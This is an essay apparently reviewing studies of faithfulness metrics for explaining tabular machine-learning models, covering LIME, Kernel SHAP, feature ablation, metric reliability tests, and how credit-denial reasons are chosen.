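*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* covers many more datasets but only two faithfulness metrics. Tomás Pereira and three colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model (boosted trees) on 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. From each dataset they chose up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three misclassified. They explained each prediction with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation.

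The metrics were Faithfulness Estimate, which correlates the attributions with the changes in the model's score when features are perturbed, and selectivity, which is the area under the curve of the score as features are removed one by one. The results were sorted into ten bins by the model's F1 score, a classification measure that balances false alarms against missed cases.

Higher values of Faithfulness Estimate are normally better, but Pereira and colleagues reversed the sign so that lower would be better on every metric in their study. An entry of −0.907 in their results therefore means a correlation of +0.907, which is very good. The table below restores the usual sign. It covers the rows that all three models classified correctly, and its averages weight each bin equally.

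| Metric and F1 bin | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate, 85–90 (higher is better) | −0.08 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Faithfulness Estimate, 90–95 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness Estimate, average of ten bins | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Selectivity, 85–90 (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.563 | 0.542 |
| Selectivity, 90–95 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.530 |
| Selectivity, average of ten bins | 0.511 | 0.519 | 0.505 |

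The three explainers' scores differ widely on Faithfulness Estimate but barely on selectivity. Both metrics rank feature ablation best, Faithfulness Estimate in all ten bins and selectivity in nine. Kernel SHAP beats LIME in every bin on Faithfulness Estimate, but LIME beats Kernel SHAP in eight of the ten on selectivity, including the two shown.

This reversal is only weak evidence that selectivity favours LIME. The largest gap in selectivity between LIME and Kernel SHAP is 0.033, in the 90–95 bin, where LIME's results range from 0.383 to 0.658. The bins also aren't independent, because the same dataset can appear in several of them with different models. On the rows that all three models got wrong, the metrics rank the two explainers in opposite orders in only five bins. There is strong evidence, however, that selectivity does not reproduce Kernel SHAP's large lead.

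A small gap in selectivity doesn't mean two explanations are equally good. On the credit model, the ablation and Shapley vectors scored +1 and −1 on Faithfulness Estimate, yet their deletion areas were 0.63 and 0.57. Every explanation's curve starts at the row's score and ends at the baseline's, which limits how far the areas can differ.

Pereira and colleagues also report lower faithfulness on the misclassified rows, especially for LIME. The averages fall only from 0.14 to 0.09 for LIME, from 0.42 to 0.40 for Kernel SHAP and from 0.88 to 0.87 for feature ablation. An explanation can describe a model's mistakes as accurately as its correct predictions, so there is no strong reason to expect a fall.

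### Metrics that resemble an explainer

Feature ablation gets near-perfect results on Faithfulness Estimate, with a best result of at least 0.96 in every F1 bin. This is poor evidence that it is the best explainer, because the metric largely repeats feature ablation's own calculation. Pereira and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest selectivity as a fairer way to compare feature ablation with the other two explainers. Selectivity removes features cumulatively, so it doesn't simply repeat feature ablation's calculation, but it is only a partial remedy because it also replaces the removed features with a baseline.

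The comparison also puts LIME and Kernel SHAP at a disadvantage because each had only 200 samples. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* cites a standard rule for Kernel SHAP of 2,048 samples plus two per feature, or about 2,230 for the average table in this benchmark, which has 93 features. Feature ablation needs no random samples, so it has no sampling error. Some of its lead may reflect the small number of samples given to LIME and Kernel SHAP.

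PGI can favour particular explainers too. Rawal and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that an evaluator can define PGI's perturbations so that the metric emulates LIME or SHAP exactly and gives that explainer a perfect score. Yeh and colleagues proved that infidelity has the same weakness.

This resemblance can be a problem when someone has tampered with the model. In 2025, Rawal and colleagues misled LIME and SHAP with models that discriminate on real rows but not on the unrealistic rows that these explainers generate. On such models, PGI and PGU had a 50% error rate in choosing between the correct explanation and a misleading one, which is no better than chance. Both metrics rely on similar unrealistic rows, so a model that misleads the explainers can also make the metrics fail to detect the misleading explanations.

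*A Comparative Study* has a milder version of the problem. It compares four ways of rating the columns of relational databases, and its two fidelity measures use the same replacement values as three of them. The fourth, mask learning, mixes in values from other rows while it learns, so it faces a test designed around its rivals. Similar fidelity can also hide different explanations. On one regression task, Kernel SHAP and mask learning had nearly equal fidelity for the top 20% of columns, although the similarity of their rankings was only 0.68 on a scale where 1 means identical. (These importances describe a whole model, not single predictions.)

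*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how much the replacement value matters. Its explainer, also called VARSHAP, rates a feature by how much fixing its value reduces the variation in the model's output under small random changes. The paper compares it with Kernel SHAP and LIME on a wine-quality table, a Parkinson's disease table with a numerical outcome, and small images of handwritten digits, so the results are only partly about tabular classification. Each faithfulness metric was calculated twice, once with "uniform" replacement values and once with "black" ones, which are terms from image work for random values and blacked-out pixels.

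The next table shows four of the eight versions of the explainers, with their average ranks among all eight (1 is best, 8 is worst).

| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation, uniform | Faithfulness correlation, black | Faithfulness Estimate, uniform | Faithfulness Estimate, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, values from the data | 2.13 | 6.63 | 2.13 | 6.63 |
| Kernel SHAP, zero baseline | 5.63 | 3.75 | 5.63 | 3.88 |
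| LIME, sparsity 1.5 | 6.38 | 3.25 | 6.88 | 3.00 |
| VARSHAP, width 0.6 | 2.75 | 5.38 | 2.63 | 4.50 |

When only the replacement value changes, Kernel SHAP with values from the data drops from first of the eight explainers to last on both metrics. Kernel SHAP with a zero baseline improves, as one would expect if explainers score better when the metric removes features the same way they do. LIME improves even more, which this doesn't obviously explain.

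These average ranks can be used to compare the effect of the formula with the effect of the replacement value. Across all eight versions, Spearman's correlation is:

- 0.93 between the two metrics when both use uniform values;
- 0.81 between the two metrics when both use black values;
- −0.76 between faithfulness correlation with uniform values and with black values;
- −0.92 between Faithfulness Estimate with uniform values and with black values.

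Two different metrics therefore agree closely when they use the same replacement value, while changing the replacement value within a single metric nearly reverses its rankings. The eight versions come from only three explainers, so the exact correlations are not very reliable. But their signs are clear, so a reported "Faithfulness Estimate" is nearly impossible to interpret without its replacement value.

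### Whether LIME is stable but unfaithful

LIME has the lowest average Faithfulness Estimate in all ten of Pereira and colleagues' bins for correctly classified rows, but it is often the most stable explainer. They changed each row slightly 20 times and measured how much its explanation changed. In the 90–95 bin, the average change was 0.18 for LIME, 0.64 for feature ablation and 1.36 for Kernel SHAP. Feature ablation had a smaller average change than LIME in half of the bins, but LIME had the smallest maximum change in all ten.

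The low faithfulness may be due to the kernel width of 0.1 that Pereira and colleagues used, which gives weight only to samples very close to the row being explained. They suggest that this neighbourhood may be too narrow to capture enough of the model's behaviour.

*Explanations Go Linear* found a similar pattern with boosted trees on 18 real tables. LIME scored 0.978 for stability and SHAP 0.373, but SHAP was the most faithful explainer and LIME scored only 0.230 for faithfulness. Unlike the metrics above, the paper's faithfulness metric checks whether rows with similar model scores have similar explanations, by correlating the differences between explanations with the differences between scores.

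The metric is a doubtful test of faithfulness because two rows can reach the same score for different reasons. On the credit model, an applicant with only collateral and another with only a guarantor both score 0.7. Their correct Shapley vectors are (0.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0), and the metric would penalise an explainer for that difference.

The same paper also compared the explainers with known answers on synthetic classifiers, and there LIME did better than SHAP in four of five settings:

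| Features (informative + irrelevant) | LIME, similarity to known answer | SHAP, similarity to known answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| 8 + 0 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| 16 + 0 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 16 + 16 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 16 + 48 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

This isn't a direct reversal, because the synthetic classifiers were different models and the paper used a different version of SHAP for the boosted trees. With 16 or more features, both explainers are so far from the known answer that LIME's lead matters little in practice. But these results make it hard to call LIME simply the less faithful of the two.

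LIME is also not always stable. Gajewski and colleagues measured the largest change in an explanation under small perturbations, and the three versions of LIME took the bottom three of eight places. On another stability metric, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input, a version of LIME came first. Whether LIME is stable therefore depends on the settings and the metric, as does whether it is faithful.

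### How general the evidence is

The two main studies overlap little. Both used logistic regressions, but Barr and colleagues also used neural networks, while Pereira and colleagues used two kinds of tree ensemble. Kernel SHAP is the only explainer in both. The ablation measure and selectivity both remove features in order of importance, but the ablation measure tracks performance on a whole table, while selectivity tracks the score on a single row. Neither study includes comprehensiveness, infidelity or AXE, so they can't show whether those metrics would agree with the ones tested.

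A third study fills part of the gap. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, used 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets and four families of model. They propose a metric of their own, based on the idea that a good explanation should make it possible to rebuild the model's predictions. For SHAP and LIME, they do this as follows:

1. Sort the training rows into up to 20 bins by the value of one feature, such as income.
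2. Average the feature's attributions within each bin, and join the averages into a curve.
3. Repeat for every feature.
4. Predict the output for a new row by reading one value from each curve and adding them up.
5. Measure how closely these predictions match the model's own output on rows that the explainer never saw.

They then damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six metrics detected the damage. Infidelity failed when they permuted an explanation. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how widely an explanation spreads importance over the features, even gave the damaged version better scores. Those two results are unsurprising because neither metric uses the model. Infidelity's failure is more worrying because it is meant to check that attributions predict changes in the model's output.

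The paper's own metric is limited for single predictions because it averages within bins, which discards differences between applicants with the same income. The best explainer also depended on the data. Partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature, slightly beat SHAP when the features were independent, but SHAP did better on real tables with dependent features. A ranking of explainers from one table may therefore not hold on another, even with the same metric.

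*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that, on images, metrics with similar mechanisms tend to rank explainers similarly, which suggests they are likely to agree on tabular models too. Metrics that remove or restore pixels step by step form one such group, and Faithfulness Estimate and faithfulness correlation form another. According to the paper, using only one type of metric can bias the result.

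For models that read documents, *DocXEval* (2026) found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics, including Faithfulness Estimate, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the others. Infidelity also behaved differently from the other metrics in Selbæk and Hammer's test, which is a reason to check it with damaged explanations before relying on it for a new table. Gajewski and colleagues' results show that metrics can agree simply because they share a replacement value, so the agreement among the other five is less reassuring than it looks.

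## Whether disagreement is measurement error or a difference in the question

Two faithfulness metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders because at least one of them is inaccurate, or because both are accurate but test different claims about the model. In the first case, researchers should test the metrics and drop the poor ones. In the second, no test of the metrics can settle which one to use. Most studies of the metrics look for measurement error, while Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics mainly test different claims. Each account fits some of the reversals reported so far.

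### Reliability tests from psychology

Psychologists distinguish the *validity* of a test (whether it measures what it is meant to measure) from its *reliability* (whether it gives consistent results). In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this distinction to faithfulness metrics for image classifiers. They argue that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Checking validity requires known correct explanations, which they lacked, so they tested reliability.

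The experiment used one neural network, 10,000 small photographs, four explainers and an edge detector, which highlights outlines in a picture without using the model. The metrics were Faithfulness Estimate and the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC). AOPC follows the same steps as the deletion metric but averages the falls in score, so higher is better. A second version replaces the lowest-ranked pixels first and should produce small falls.

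- **Agreement across images:** does the metric rank the explainers in the same order on every image? Krippendorff's $\alpha$ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, Faithfulness Estimate reached only 0.09.
- **Agreement across explainers:** does an image that gets a good result with one explainer also get one with the others? Average correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.67.
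- **Agreement across metrics:** Faithfulness Estimate had correlations of 0.00 to 0.34 with highest-first AOPC, and slightly negative ones with lowest-first AOPC.

The two versions of AOPC ranked the explainers in opposite orders overall, and the edge detector was among the best when the lowest-ranked pixels were perturbed first.

Even an accurate metric can have a low $\alpha$, because an explainer may describe the model well on some rows and badly on others, which changes the ranking of explainers from row to row. High agreement across explainers is also hard to interpret. If the model's score for a row is far above its score for the baseline, removing features in any order produces large falls, so the metric may be measuring the row more than the explanation. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they generally are.

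All three checks would work on tabular data, but a fourth, repeat testing, would be more informative. Tomsett and colleagues skipped it because their explainers always gave the same output. LIME and Kernel SHAP, however, sample at random, and so do the metrics PGI and faithfulness correlation. Running a metric twice on the same explanation would show how much of its result is sampling noise, and a large difference between the runs could only be measurement error.

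### Telling real explanations from random ones

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) opens with a one-line film review for which, by sufficiency, word omission ranked first of four explainers and LIME ranked last. The two swapped places under a metric that counts how many top words must be removed before the predicted class changes.

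To choose between metrics, they defined *diagnosticity*. For a metric $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$ of the same prediction,

$$D(F) = P\bigl(F \text{ ranks } u \text{ above } v \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v\bigr)$$

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so the study paired a real explainer's output with random numbers and assumed that the real output was more faithful. If that assumption has a probability below $\varepsilon$ of being wrong for each pair, the error in diagnosticity is also below $\varepsilon$. The study generated 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT (a pretrained language model) and a smaller convolutional network (CNN).

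| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73% | 75% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with output | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8% | 10% | 1 |

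Guessing would score 50% if there were no ties. The last metric scores so badly mainly because removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so most pairs tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both accurate on this test and take little compute.

That is good evidence against the last metric, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the top two, which give opposite rankings on the credit model. The result can also depend on which explainer supplies the supposedly faithful explanations. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), we can compare each credit vector with a random ordering of the features, using only the top feature. Comprehensiveness ranks the ablation vector above the random ordering two-thirds of the time, but never ranks the Shapley vector above it. Sufficiency ranks the Shapley vector above it one-third of the time, but never the ablation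 vector. An evaluator would therefore select comprehensiveness if the pairs were built from ablation, and sufficiency if they were built from Shapley values.

On tables, diagnosticity would identify metrics that give good scores to random numbers, as PGI and PGU did in Rawal and colleagues' experiments. Its assumption that real explainers beat random ones is less safe where features interact, since LIME gave irrelevant columns almost as much importance as chance would in Katakam's benchmark. A better option on tables, which Chan and colleagues leave to future work, is to use a linear model and pair random numbers with an explanation known to be correct.

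### MetaQuantus

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, software that tests a metric by changing either the input or the model's weights. A *minor* change leaves the predicted class the same and should barely affect the metric's results. A *disruptive* change alters the predicted class and should make the results worse. MetaQuantus checks each expectation in two ways and averages the four scores, with 1 as the best possible score.

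The table shows results for two faithfulness metrics on the ImageNet photo dataset, averaged over the two kinds of disturbance. The last column is for a fake metric that Hedström and colleagues built to check their own method. It always returns the same numbers.

| Test | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel-flipping | Fake metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar results after a minor change | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1 |
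| Same ranking of explainers after a minor change | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Different results after a disruptive change | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Worse results after a disruptive change | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against faithfulness correlation. The test compared three explainers, so a metric that ranked them at random would score 0.33. Faithfulness correlation was no better than random at keeping its rankings after a change too small to alter the prediction.

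The average is less useful because the fake metric beats faithfulness correlation on it. The first row hardly separates real metrics either. Its values are mean p-values from a significance test, which are about 0.5 when the differences are pure noise, so 0.51 and 0.52 are about as good as a metric can do if its results vary at all.

The disruptive tests in MetaQuantus scramble the model's weights and rerun the explainer on the scrambled model. They rely on the doubtful assumption that the new explanation should score worse, when it may describe the scrambled model perfectly well. For example, if someone scrambles the coefficients of a linear score, feature ablation will still correctly get +1 on Faithfulness Estimate, and MetaQuantus would count this against the metric.

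Reliability isn't enough to choose a replacement value. Hedström and colleagues tried faithfulness correlation with 12 combinations of replacement value and group size, and found little difference in reliability. But in Gajewski and colleagues' results, changing the replacement value nearly reversed the ranking of explainers. Two replacement values can therefore be similarly reliable and still produce nearly opposite rankings. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid.

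Their experiments cover only images. In a later tutorial, Hedström (2024) states that MetaQuantus also supports tables, but demonstrates it on photographs. On a table, MetaQuantus could test whether a metric's ranking of explainers stays the same after rounding incomes to the nearest hundred. The evaluator would need a different kind of minor change for categorical columns, and a different way to disturb decision trees, which don't have a neural network's weights.

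### Metrics as claims about the model

Shanklin and colleagues break a metric down into three choices: which altered rows to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses. For an explanation $e$ of a row $x$,

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

Here $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ rates the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings, usually by averaging. Eight metrics have been rewritten in this form, without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and sorted into three groups.

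| Group | Claim about the model | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attributions predict or track the changes in score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the top features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support | The top features keep the score high by themselves, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

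Metrics in the same group can still differ. Comprehensiveness and highest-first AOPC both count a fall in the score as favourable and differ only in the rows they compare, while PGI counts a change in either direction as favourable. AXE isn't among the eight but seems to fit. It compares a row with real rows that have similar values in the top columns, counts the same predicted class as favourable, and combines the results by majority vote. ROAR and other retraining methods don't fit, because they change the model as well as its inputs.

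Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and row, the metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent, using the four-feature model on which three explanations each came first on a different metric.

The proof works because the metrics read the model's score on different rows. Infidelity, removing one feature at a time, uses only rows with three features on. With $k = 2$, the other two metrics use only rows with two on. Compare an explanation that names features 2 and 3 with one that names features 3 and 4:

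- Sufficiency uses the rows that keep the named features. Keeping 2 and 3 gives a score of 0.35 and keeping 3 and 4 gives 0.30, so the explanation naming 2 and 3 wins.
- Comprehensiveness uses the rows that remain after removing them. Removing 2 and 3 leaves 0.25 and removing 3 and 4 leaves only 0.05, so the explanation naming 3 and 4 wins.

These are four different rows, so whoever builds the model can set their scores almost independently. Every number is exact, so a larger sample would not remove the reversal. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often.

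Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is one requirement with details left open, rather than a single quantity that metrics estimate with varying success. One of their arguments is that each rewritten metric matches the original exactly, so the metrics differ in what they define and not in how well they compute it. This argument is weak, because a broken thermometer also defines an exact quantity, its own reading, and still gets the temperature wrong.

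Their stronger argument is that an explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim, and an attribution vector doesn't specify one. The vector (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) could be a prediction of how far the score falls when each feature is removed, a ranking, or a way of picking out the top two features. Someone has to choose one of these interpretations before anyone can check the vector's accuracy. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two explainers is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

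### Notices that explain a denial of credit

How an explanation will be used can narrow the choice. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of the *adverse action notice*, which US lenders must send when they deny credit and which must state the "principal reasons". Official guidance on Regulation B, which governs these notices, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason but need not explain how or why a factor counted. The guidance prescribes no single method for selecting the reasons. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

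For credit scoring systems, the guidance allows lenders to cite only factors that the system scored. This settles the earlier dispute about duplicate columns for these notices. If column B always equals column A and the model uses only A, AXE gives a perfect score to an explanation naming B, but a lender couldn't lawfully give B as a reason. AXE alone is therefore not enough to approve a notice.

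In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it:

1. Group related columns into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference among the factors, using Shapley values with the reference as the baseline ("B-Shap").
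4. Name the $k$ factors with the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to maximising a variant of faithfulness correlation. Let $N$ be the factors that a notice names and $D$ a group of factors drawn with the Kernel SHAP weights. With $s$ now the log-odds of default, the notice's score is

$$\operatorname{corr}_{D}\Bigl(s(x) - s(x_{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\Bigr)$$

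A notice scores well if replacing more of its factors with the reference values correlates with larger falls in the log-odds. For notices of the same length, this correlation is a shifted and rescaled version of the mean B-Shap value of the named factors, so the two always rank them the same way. Anyone who adopts the procedure in effect also adopts a faithfulness metric and has to defend it.

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's credit limit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. B-Shap splits this 4 equally between them. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The table compares three possible two-reason notices, with the best result in each column in bold.

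| Factors named | Mean B-Shap value | Correlation | Fall from correcting both | Rise the two cause by themselves | Average fall from correcting only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **2.75** | **0.69** | 5.5 | **5.5** | 2.75 |
| History, delinquency | 2.5 | 0.60 | **7** | 3 | 3.5 |
| History, utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The last three columns correspond to comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the effects of single changes. Replacing history with utilisation in the middle row would give the same results. The Wells Fargo procedure selects delinquency and inquiries as the factors to list in the notice. If the lender's record of utilisation were wrong, correcting it would help this applicant more than correcting either listed factor, but the applicant would not learn from the notice that it was worth checking.

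That counts against B-Shap, because one purpose of the notices is to help people find errors and improve their applications. But it doesn't show that changing one factor at a time should decide the reasons instead. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one at a time would credit neither, just as ablation credits neither form of security on the credit model. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions and the choice of correlation that the procedure implies.

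They consider the choice of reference largely settled. The notice explains why the lender denied the applicant instead of approving them, so the reference should be close to the standard for approval. One of the guidance's examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every column.

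The choice of reference applicant can change which reason comes first. Suppose each percentage point of utilisation adds 0.04 to the log-odds of default and each year of credit history subtracts 0.3, and an applicant has 70% utilisation and 4 years of history. Against a strong reference with 20% utilisation and 15 years of history, history contributes 3.3 and utilisation 2.0. Against a borderline reference with 40% and 5 years, history contributes only 0.3 and utilisation 1.2. The strong reference would make history the first reason, although the applicant has only one year less history than someone who barely passed.

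### Which reversals look like error

Measurement error is clearest when the correct answer is known. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) tested its own "truthfulness" metric on linear models, whose explanations should all be perfectly truthful. At the strictest tolerance, the metric gave a perfect score of 0 on two datasets, but scores on the third ranged from 0.58 to 1.29, depending on the noise level. Loosening the tolerance to 0.01 lowered these to between 0.01 and 0.22. The explanations hadn't changed, so the nonzero scores came from the metric's settings.

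Faithfulness correlation's unstable rankings on ImageNet also look like measurement error, as does any result that depends on which 20 groups of columns a toolkit happened to draw. PGI scored random numbers above integrated gradients on Spambase. This is probably error too, because PGI's perturbations can give emails negative word frequencies, and no one needs to know how a spam filter treats such emails.

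The reversals between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on small models with exact scores come from a difference in the question. Tomsett and colleagues' opposite rankings are a mixed case. They treat the conflict as a sign of unreliability, but Shanklin and colleagues' framework would predict it, because highest-first AOPC tests dependence and lowest-first AOPC tests something close to retained support. The edge detector could also succeed without measurement error. Overwriting flat patches of colour with the average colour removes little information, so an explanation that ranks those patches low can be right about the model by luck. But Tomsett and colleagues' results also changed with the pixel replacement method, which was unrelated to any question they were asking.

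Replacement values are the hardest case, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that disagreement caused by them could be either measurement error or a difference in the question. For a credit notice, replacing an applicant's income with that of a borderline approved applicant is part of the question. If an evaluator uses zero only because it is the software's default, a reversal caused by switching to the median is no more informative than noise. The same reversal can therefore be a real difference in one study and an error in another, depending on whether the evaluator had a reason for choosing the replacement value.

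For most tabular results, nobody can yet tell whether disagreement between metrics comes from measurement error or from a difference in what they test. In Pereira and colleagues' study, for example, two metrics ranked LIME and Kernel SHAP in opposite orders, which could be because the metrics test different claims or because of sampling noise.

### An experiment to separate the two

A table with ten independent on/off columns has 1,024 possible rows. An evaluator could run a model on every row, calculate each metric exactly and treat every row as realistic. The experiment would start with a model whose score is the sum of the features' effects. Every removal metric should then give its best result to the same explanation, so a metric that ranks a damaged version of it higher is faulty. The evaluator would then add interactions between features step by step and, at each step, work out the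 best explanation for each claim separately.

If the metrics measure different things, reversals should appear only once the interactions are strong enough, and remain when the calculation is exact. Each metric should also still detect damage to the explanation that is correct for what it measures. If measurement error is the main cause, reversals should already appear on the additive score at ordinary sample sizes and disappear as the samples grow.

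We can blend the credit model's original score with the version that counts each form of security separately, giving the original a weight of $\lambda$. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), removing collateral lowers the blended score by $0.3(1-\lambda)$ and removing the job lowers it by 0.2. When $\lambda$ is below one third, ablation and Shapley values both rank collateral first, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency at $k = 1$ can't distinguish the two explainers. Above one third, ablation ranks the job first, and the two metrics rank the explainers in opposite orders even though the calculation involves no sampling.

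Hand-written scores may not behave like trained models. Tomsett and colleagues tried simple image models with known answers early in their work and found that the results didn't carry over to more complex ones. But ten on/off columns allow only 1,024 possible rows, so the evaluator could also run a trained neural network or boosted trees on all of them and repeat the whole experiment on the kinds of model that people need explainers for.
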